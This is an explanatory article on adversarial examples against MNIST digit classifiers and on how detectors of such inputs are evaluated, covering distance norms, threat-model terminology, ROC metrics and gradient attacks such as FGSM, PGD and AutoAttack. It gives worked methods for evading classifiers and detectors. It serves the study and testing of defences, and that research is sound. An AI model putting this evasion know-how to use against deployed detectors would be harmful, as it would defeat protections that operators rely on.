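# Adversarial attacks and adversary models in the testing of detectors on MNIST

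## Adversarial examples, detectors and the MNIST digits

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels it wrongly. The attacker usually computes the change from the classifier itself, and in a photograph it can be too faint to see. A detector labels each input natural or adversarial so that a system can reject the adversarial ones. Researchers have tested many detectors first, or only, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The results vary a great deal with the attack used and with what the attacker knew about the detector.

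### The digits and the classifier

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers that researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black background) to 1 (white ink). The digits come from handwriting samples that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gathered from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The makers of the dataset shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then placed its centre of mass in the middle of the larger frame, which leaves a margin of mostly empty pixels around it.

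Modern methods find the task easy. A simple linear classifier can get about 12% of the test images wrong, whereas the standard convolutional network that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used for their experiments labels 99.4% correctly. A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers. The early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture and respond to local patterns such as strokes and corners, and later layers combine those responses. The last layer produces ten raw scores, one per digit, which researchers call logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

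pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an image of a 3 produces a logit of 8 for "3", 5 for "8" and 0 for each other digit. Softmax gives "3" a probability of about 95%, "8" about 4.7%, and the remaining eight digits about 0.3% combined. The classifier picks the digit with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

A loss function measures how badly the output fits a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. If the network gives "3" a probability of 95%, the loss for that label is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. If the probability fell to 1%, the loss would rise to 4.6. During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight in the network and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same method, with the weights fixed, to calculate how the loss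 changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, a list of 784 numbers that shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. Most of the attacks that researchers use against detectors use this gradient.

### What counts as a small change

Carlini and Wagner call an input natural if someone created it without hostile intent, as with every image in the MNIST training and test sets. Given a natural image x that the classifier correctly labels l, an untargeted attack looks for an image x′ close to x that receives any other label. In a targeted attack, x′ must receive a chosen wrong label t, as when the classifier labels a 3 as a 7. Every successful targeted example also meets the untargeted definition, so the untargeted task is easier. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, call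 targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic", and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users.

"Close" needs a measure. Most work uses one of three, all of which take the difference between the two images pixel by pixel. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which means squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, however many others changed too. All three belong to a single family,

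‖d‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with L-infinity as the limit for large p and L0 as a counting rule that by convention shares the name.

The same change can be large in one norm and small in another. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels by 0.3, the L-infinity size is 0.3, but the L2 size is √(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The table lists this case with some others.

| Change to an MNIST image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
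|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 pixels go from black to white | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.3 caps the L2 size of a change at 8.4, but an L2 size does not determine the largest change to any one pixel. For example, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on an unprotected MNIST network needs a mean L2 change of 2.05. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.07 per pixel, but flipping four pixels from black to white gives nearly the same L2 change, 2.0.

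The perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The distortion is the size of the change an attack actually made, which papers on detectors mostly report as a mean L2 distance. A budget of 0.3 and a distortion of 2.05 are therefore not directly comparable.

None of the norms matches how people judge similarity between images. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel produces a large L2 change that hardly anyone would notice. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and they decline to say which of the three norms is best. They use all three because earlier attacks and defences had used them.

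### Spam filters, digits and the turn to detection

Adversarial attacks predate the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli date the first to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer could evade it by changing the words with the largest weights first.

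For a while it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy for disguising malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of them against a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli think this robustness was an illusion, because the strategy was good enough to evade linear classifiers but too crude for nonlinear ones. They argue that a system's resistance to an attack that wasn't aimed at it gives no meaningful information about its resistance to a stronger attack, and the same issue arises with detectors.

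In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a stronger attack, which they had first published in 2013. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill until the label changes, then continues so that the classifier becomes confident in its mistake. They demonstrated it on MNIST with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. Starting from a correctly labelled 3, the attack altered the image in small steps, up to a total change of 5,000 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255 (about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white). The classifier reliably labelled the result a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. When the researchers added a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s, they got a visible blend of the two digits instead.

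Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the original MNIST experiment used a linear classifier. The neural networks in the original paper classified PDF files.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) developed a similar attack while trying to understand what deep networks learn, and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected obvious changes to the objects or the background, but the changes were almost invisible.

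In MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel, an L2 distance of about 1.8, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Larger random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random sampling around an image almost never finds the directions that cause errors. Some of the adversarial examples also caused errors in networks other than the one used to make them.

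*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such directions exist mainly because deep networks are so linear, whereas earlier explanations had appealed to their extreme nonlinearity. As a simplified example, suppose that the gap between the logits for "3" and "8" is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that average 0.05 in size, and ignore the pixel limits at 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction narrows the gap, the gap shrinks by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. That is more than the lead of 3 in the example above, so the label flips, though no single pixel has changed much. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

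Researchers first tried to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, but many attempts failed or helped only a little. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, seemed to be an exception. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner built new attacks that succeeded against it every time. A year later they judged that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and observed that researchers had turned to detecting them instead. They collected ten detection schemes from seven recent papers. Detection seems easier than correct classification because a detector only has to flag an adversarial image, without identifying the original digit.

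### What a detector produces

Some detectors examine the image itself, while others examine the values inside the classifier as it processes the image. Nearly all of them reduce the evidence to a single score and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest arrangement, the system rejects every input whose score exceeds the threshold. Some detectors instead estimate how typical an input is, so a low score is the suspicious one. An input that passes keeps the label the classifier gave it.

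Designs fall into three broad groups:

- A second network, or an extra output on the classifier, learns from examples of both kinds to separate natural inputs from adversarial ones.
- A statistical test checks whether the pixels, or the features that the classifier computes from them, look like those of natural images.
- A comparison runs the classifier again after altering the input or the network, for instance by blurring the image or switching off random units, on the theory that natural images keep their label and adversarial ones often lose it.

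Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it flags by mistake. Imagine a detector that gives five natural digits the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five adversarial ones the scores 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The result depends on where the designer sets the threshold:

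| Threshold | Adversarial inputs flagged | Natural inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 22 of the 25 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

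The AUC can hide how a detector performs at the false-alarm rates that matter in practice. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial inputs above every natural input and the remaining 10% below every natural input. Detector B scores 10% of natural inputs above every adversarial input and the other 90% below. Both have an AUC of 0.9. If the designer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of natural inputs, A catches 90% of the attacks and B catches none.

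Even a 1% false-positive rate matters on MNIST, because it means rejecting 100 of the 10,000 test images, while the classifier with 99.4% accuracy gets only about 60 wrong. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector report at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Accuracy alone is a poor substitute because, as they point out, a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flagged a natural image, but worthless if its errors were mostly false alarms.

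Once the designer has fixed the detector and its threshold, the false-positive rate depends only on the natural images, which are the same for everyone using MNIST, while the true-positive rate depends on the adversarial images, which the attacker chooses. If a different attack produced five images with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, the detector in the example would flag one of them at a threshold of 0.50. That is 20%, the same rate at which it flags natural digits, so the detector would be no better than chance at that threshold, even though it had not changed. Whether an attacker could find such images depends partly on whether they know that the detector exists and how much they know about how it works.

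## What an adversary model specifies

A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. An adversary model, also called a threat model, gives that description in three parts: what the attacker wants, what they can do to the input, and what they know about the system. Biggio and colleagues set out these parts (goal, capability and knowledge) in the 2013 paper that introduced their gradient attack. They also wrote the attacker's problem in a form that contains all three:

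minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original input, and g is the classifier's score for the class that the attacker wants to escape. The attacker's goal is to lower that score. The distance limit d_max describes the attacker's capability. The hat on g represents the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge can compute g itself, and any other attacker has to use an estimate.

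### Goal, capability and knowledge

A detector adds a second condition to the attacker's goal. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the altered image x′ a wrong label and the detector labels x′ natural.

The exact condition for a successful attack depends on the design of the detector. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, run a second, differently trained classifier beside the original and reject any image on which the two disagree. An attack therefore succeeds only if both classifiers give the image the same wrong label. If one labels an altered 9 as a 4 and the other labels it as a 7, the detector rejects the image.

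Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat a successful targeted attack as stronger evidence against a defence than a successful untargeted one, whereas a defender has the harder task when arguing that untargeted attacks fail. On MNIST, an untargeted attacker can run a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong digits and keep the result that changed the image least, so a designer who shows only that attacks towards one of those digits fail has not tested the other eight.

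An attacker might also want something other than a wrong label. Biggio and Roli distinguish three kinds of violation: of integrity, where a malicious input gets through; of availability, where the system stops working for legitimate users; and of privacy. Making a detector reject genuine digits would violate availability. Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors all concern integrity.

Capability covers the norm, the perturbation budget and the number of queries, meaning how many inputs the attacker may submit to see the system's response. Biggio and colleagues say that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's effort. For a spam filter, it might count altered words. In a malicious PDF, the attacker can add content but cannot easily remove any. MNIST has no such practical constraint, so the choice of norm is largely a convention.

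A fair test of a defence stays within the budget its designer stated. Athalye and colleagues could often find imperceptible adversarial examples by exceeding the budget a defence paper had claimed, but they kept to it because only an attack within the budget shows that the original claim was wrong. Carlini and Wagner set no budget in their detector tests and reported the mean distortion instead. Their success rates should be read together with the distortion, because an attack that succeeds every time may still have to change the image visibly.

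Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge with four components, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A detector needs a second list of the same kind. Its training data may include adversarial examples, its features may be pixels or values from inside the classifier, and its parameters include the rejection threshold. If the detector uses random numbers, the list needs a further item for them.

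Some of this information cannot be secret on MNIST, because the features are the pixels and anyone can download the training digits. To imitate an attacker who lacks the exact training data, Carlini and Wagner often split the training set in half and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, a limit on control over training labels, and query access. Tests of detectors on MNIST normally grant control of the test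 inputs and sometimes query access. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

The taxonomy has three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what it can learn from queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box knowledge includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the defences. If the detector is part of the system, an attacker who knows all the classifier's weights but does not know the detector exists is a grey-box attacker under this taxonomy.

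### Three adversaries and their conflicting labels

Carlini and Wagner define their adversaries by what each knows about the detector:

- A zero-knowledge adversary generates adversarial examples on the unsecured classifier and is not aware that the detector is in place.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary is aware that a given detection scheme protects the classifier, knows the detector's parameters, and can use them to try to evade the classifier and the detector simultaneously.
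- A limited-knowledge adversary is aware of the detection scheme and knows how the designer trained it, but has access neither to the trained detector nor to the exact training data.

The "zero" in "zero-knowledge adversary" refers only to knowledge of the detector. In the experiments, this adversary has the classifier's architecture and weights and computes gradients through it. The limited-knowledge adversary also has the classifier if it is separate from the detector, but if one network does both jobs, the adversary has no access to that network.

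Carlini and Wagner credit the three models to Biggio and colleagues, but that paper describes only two, perfect and limited knowledge, and applies both to a single classifier with no separate detector. Biggio and Roli later added a zero-knowledge attacker, but their attacker knows almost nothing even about the classifier and learns by querying it. They equate perfect, limited and zero knowledge with white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks.

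Papers on detectors have since mixed the two vocabularies. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) cites Carlini and Wagner for a zero-knowledge attacker who lacks the classifier's architecture and parameters, but Carlini and Wagner did not define the attacker that way. Alam and colleagues keep the original definition but call this adversary "black-box", acknowledging in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner did not. Carlini and Wagner use "black-box" for the limited-knowledge attack. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of the confusion by using white-, grey- and black-box for knowledge of the classifier and zero, limited and perfect for knowledge of the detector.

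| Source | Label | Access to the classifier | Knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | Full | Unaware of it |
| Alam and colleagues | Zero-knowledge, "black-box" | Full | Unaware of it |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Zero-knowledge | Knows the classifier | Does not know the technique |
| Sivamani and colleagues | Zero-knowledge, "black-box" | No architecture or parameters | Unaware of it |
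| Biggio and Roli | Zero-knowledge, "black-box" | Queries, perhaps a substitute model | No separate detector considered |
| Carlini and Wagner | Limited-knowledge, "black-box" | Full, if separate from the detector | Type and training method |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Limited-knowledge | Set on a separate scale | Type and features, but not architecture |
| Sivamani and colleagues | Limited-knowledge, "semi-white box" | Full, in their tests | None, in their tests |
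| Biggio and Roli | Limited-knowledge, "grey-box" | Features and usually the algorithm | No separate detector considered |

The same experiment can appear under three names. Sivamani and colleagues use "realistic semi-white box" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but knows nothing about the defence. Alam and colleagues would call this setting black-box, and Carlini and Wagner would call it zero-knowledge, the weakest of their three tests. "Semi-white box" is also ambiguous, because Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data but not the classifier's architecture. To compare two papers reliably, a reader has to check which parameters each attack used rather than rely on the labels.

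### Cases the definitions leave open

Some detectors use random numbers. Feinman and colleagues proposed one that runs the classifier many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. An attacker may know everything about this procedure except which units the system will switch off. Carlini and Wagner still count this attacker as having perfect knowledge, and Athalye and colleagues likewise define white-box access as knowing the distribution of the random numbers but not the draws. This seems right when the system makes fresh draws after the image arrives, because the attacker then has no draws to discover in advance.

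The answer changes if the designer draws the random numbers once and keeps them. In one version of their detector, Alam and colleagues cut each image into four or nine blocks and shuffle them into a random order that stays the same for the whole dataset. That order is a parameter of the detector, so an attacker who lacks it has limited knowledge. How much protection this gives depends on the number of possible orders. An attacker could train a substitute model for each of the 24 orders of four blocks, but nine blocks have 362,880.

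Another attacker might see only whether the system accepts or rejects an image. They know that something is screening the inputs, so they do not meet Carlini and Wagner's definition of zero knowledge. They don't know the detector's type or how the designer trained it, so they do not meet the definition of limited knowledge either. The definitions of the three adversaries do not mention queries. Researchers classify them differently elsewhere, with Biggio and colleagues listing feedback from the classifier under knowledge and Vassilev and colleagues listing query access under capability.

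An adversary model is clearer if it states the number of queries and what each one returns. An accept-or-reject answer carries at most one bit of information. If the system also returns the digit for accepted images, there are eleven possible answers, so each answer carries at most about 3.5 bits. Attackers can still succeed with limited answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks can evade classifiers with few queries, typically under 1,000, and that some of these attacks use only the final label.

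An attacker might instead know only which attack produced the adversarial examples in the detector's training set. This counts as limited knowledge of how the detector was trained, but it may be all the attacker needs, because they could choose a different attack. Sivamani and colleagues trained their detectors on adversarial images from each attack they later tested, with the same perturbation limits in training and testing. On MNIST, the combined detector caught 99.5% of images from the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, and 89.1% of those from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They left testing on attacks not used in training for future work.

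The arrangement also gives the defender knowledge that the adversary model does not specify. Sivamani and colleagues' attacker knows nothing about the detector, but the detector was trained on a full set of examples made with that attacker's method. The 99.5% figure applies to a defender who has correctly guessed which method the attacker will use.

### Whether one test can stand in for another

Carlini and Wagner begin their three tests with the zero-knowledge attack, because a detector that cannot catch an attacker who ignores it will not catch one who tries to evade it. They run the perfect-knowledge test next. They consider the limited-knowledge test interesting only if the detector caught the zero-knowledge attack but missed the perfect-knowledge one. If the perfect-knowledge attack failed, they argue, a limited-knowledge attack will fail too, since the attacker knows less.

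This is true of the best possible attack. Suppose the goal and the perturbation budget stay the same, and let V(K) be the highest success rate that any attack can reach with knowledge K. An attacker can always ignore information, so extra knowledge never lowers the maximum:

V(limited) ≤ V(perfect)

However, researchers can observe only the success rate of a particular attack, which can be far below V. The success rate of a limited-knowledge attack is a lower bound on V(perfect), so if such an attack succeeds 90% of the time, V(perfect) is at least 90%. If a perfect-knowledge attack succeeds 10% of the time, V(perfect) is at least 10% but could be much higher. The failure of one perfect-knowledge attack therefore proves nothing about how well limited-knowledge attacks can do.

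Carlini and Wagner's own work on the dropout detector illustrates the problem. Their first attack with full knowledge failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the MNIST images. If they had stopped there and applied their rule, they would have skipped the limited-knowledge test. Instead, they found a fault in their objective and fixed it, and the improved attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. Adversarial examples made this way on one model also fooled another model, trained on different data, 90% of the time, so the detector had been vulnerable to a limited-knowledge attacker all along.

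Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack as a sign that the white-box attack is poor, often because of gradient masking. Gradient masking is a property of a defence that makes gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running even after a perfect-knowledge attack has failed, as a check on that attack. The two attacks have to be compared at the same distortion. Carlini and Wagner raised the 90% to 98% by allowing 15% more distortion, which changed the adversary's capability but not its knowledge.

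The inference from zero to limited knowledge also has an exception. Carlini and Wagner reason that a limited-knowledge attacker could always repeat a successful zero-knowledge attack, which holds if both attackers have the classifier. But when a single network classifies and detects, the limited-knowledge attacker in their tests has to train a substitute, while the zero-knowledge attacker has the original unprotected classifier. Each attacker then knows something the other doesn't, so success in one test does not guarantee success in the other.

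### Why assume that the attacker knows everything

The usual argument for the perfect-knowledge test comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system apart from the key. Methods leak, and a leaked method is harder to replace than a key.

Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the attacker knows the detector's method, but not necessarily its trained parameters. A designer could treat the parameters as the key, which would make the limited-knowledge adversary the right standard. Parameters make a poor key, though. A nearly correct cipher key is normally useless, but an attacker who trains a roughly similar model can often make adversarial examples that also work on the original, an effect known as transfer. For the same reason, retraining the detector may not help much.

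A designer who calls a detector robust is claiming that no attack within the budget gets past it. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker has to find only one that does. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak adversaries and then failed against stronger ones, and widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Biggio and Roli add that designers should simulate attacks before deployment, because those who wait for real attacks can respond only after the damage is done. They describe the perfect-knowledge test as an empirical upper bound on the damage. Strictly, it is an upper bound only if the test finds the best attack.

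The main objection is that real attackers seldom have this knowledge and may not need it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. They also describe evidence from a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample would not have included attacks that gave the detector a confident wrong answer, but the finding fits other cases. In the second half of 2020, for example, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, by means that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

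Gilmer and colleagues had made a related complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), although they focused mainly on capability. They argued that few real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptibly small. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

These objections matter when deciding how to spend a security budget. A company that faces blurred screenshots should test its detector on blurred screenshots, and a detector that stops crude attacks can be worth having even if an expert could defeat it. A designer may claim security only against an attacker with limited knowledge, as long as the designer states that limit. Athalye and colleagues, for example, did not run white-box tests on a defence that was claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks.

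But the objections do not justify going back to the zero-knowledge test. The zero-knowledge adversary also computes gradients, and it has every weight of the classifier but does not know the detector exists, which is hardly more realistic than knowing both. A test on MNIST cannot estimate how often real attackers would succeed, because nobody attacks MNIST for profit. It can show whether the detector's method works against someone who is trying to defeat it, but only if the attacker knows the method.

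## Attacks that stay within a fixed perturbation budget

Once an adversary model sets a norm and a budget, anyone testing a detector still has to choose an attack. The most common kind treats the budget as fixed and tries to do as much damage as possible within it. The attack may use any image within epsilon of the original, and researchers call this set of images the epsilon ball. In the L-infinity norm the ball is really a box, because each pixel has its own separate limits. The attacker searches the box for the image with the highest loss:

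maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1

Here y is the correct label. The attacker wants the classifier to predict a wrong label, and does this by maximising the loss for y, which changes gradually and so usually shows how to alter the image. The predicted label doesn't show this, because it stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label.

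### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues solved this problem approximately, by treating the loss as linear near the original image. Let g be the input gradient. For a small change d,

L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g₇₈₄d₇₈₄

Each pixel contributes its own term, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to brighten the pixel by the full epsilon, and where it is negative, to darken it by the full epsilon. The approximate loss then rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g₇₈₄|), and no other change in the box raises it more. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

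x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The method needs a single gradient calculation. Implementations then clip the pixels to the range 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are black and cannot get darker, so those with a negative sign stay unchanged, and the L2 distortion at epsilon 0.3 falls short of the maximum of 8.4.

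Suppose a classifier for three-pixel images has weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a bias of −0.04, and labels an image "3" if the score is positive and "8" if it is negative. The image (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) scores 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.12, so the classifier labels it "3". The loss for "3" rises as the score falls, so FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. Changing each pixel by ε in these directions lowers the score by (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)ε = 0.8ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.15. At ε = 0.1 the score is still 0.04. At ε = 0.2 the image becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), the score is −0.04, and the label changes to "8". Of the eight ways to shift each of the three pixels up or down by 0.2, only this one takes the score below zero.

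For a linear classifier like this one, the approximation is exact, and FGSM finds the most damaging image in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a linear method, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an epsilon of 0.25. The same attack made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A single straight step would often fail if the network were strongly nonlinear.

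Goodfellow and colleagues presented these results as evidence for their linear explanation of adversarial examples. They also wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training. Neither purpose requires the strongest possible attack, and FGSM is weak wherever the loss is nonlinear within the box, because it tries only one corner and the gradient at the original image may point to the wrong one.

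Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that FGSM's weakness can mislead defenders. Networks they trained on FGSM images with a large budget learned to handle those images but had no resistance to an attack with many steps. Mądry and colleagues also point to a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at an epsilon of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, in which no classifier can recognise a digit, so the 70% reflected how poor the attack was.

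### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the gradient along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called their version the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts from the original image and repeats a small FGSM step:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size α is much smaller than ε, and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 steps for an ε of 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the image reach the edge of the ε-ball without making the experiments too slow.

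Some versions set the step size to epsilon divided by the number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that the image then cannot leave the epsilon ball, so clipping to the ball is unnecessary. But a pixel can reach the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack leaves some of the budget unused if the gradient changes sign partway through.

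Mądry and colleagues used larger total movement and a random start. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), has since become the standard one, and works as follows:

1. Pick a random image inside the epsilon ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
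6. Start again from other random images if time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

Projection means moving to the nearest permitted point. In the L-infinity norm, this is the same clipping that BIM uses. With an epsilon of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.1 may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so if a step takes it to 0.41, the projection returns it to 0.4. In the L2 norm, the projection shrinks any total change longer than epsilon to length epsilon. Each L2 step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than the gradient's sign.

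The random start helps when the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading, and restarts give the attack several chances to find a high loss. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many images far apart in the box, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated images with a much higher loss might exist.

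On MNIST they used an epsilon of 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. Many later papers have kept the 0.3, which is well below the 0.5 that would allow a uniform grey image. At this budget FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary network from 99.2% to 6.4%, leaving little room for a better attack to show its advantage. The differences are easier to see on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD images, a defence known as adversarial training:

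| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network misclassifies 4.4% of the digits under FGSM and 10.7% under the most thorough PGD run. The extra steps may help partly because 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, while a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range would need up to 60 steps to reach the other.

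Momentum variants add a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one before taking the sign, which steadies the direction and helps the attack escape poor local maxima. Dong, Liao and colleagues developed one in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), mainly to improve transfer between networks. They made adversarial examples from ImageNet photographs on one network and tested them on another. Iterating FGSM raised its success on the first network from 72.3% to 100% but lowered its success on the second from 28.2% to 22.8%. Adding momentum to the iterative attack kept its success at 100% on the first network and raised it to 48.8% on the second.

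### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The user of PGD chooses the step size, the number of steps and the loss function. A poor choice can make a defence look more robust than it is, which is a particular concern when the defence's designer is the one choosing. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove these choices.

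They found three faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and it does not adjust to the number of steps remaining or to a lack of progress. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, so a 1,000-step attack was not necessarily stronger than a much shorter one.

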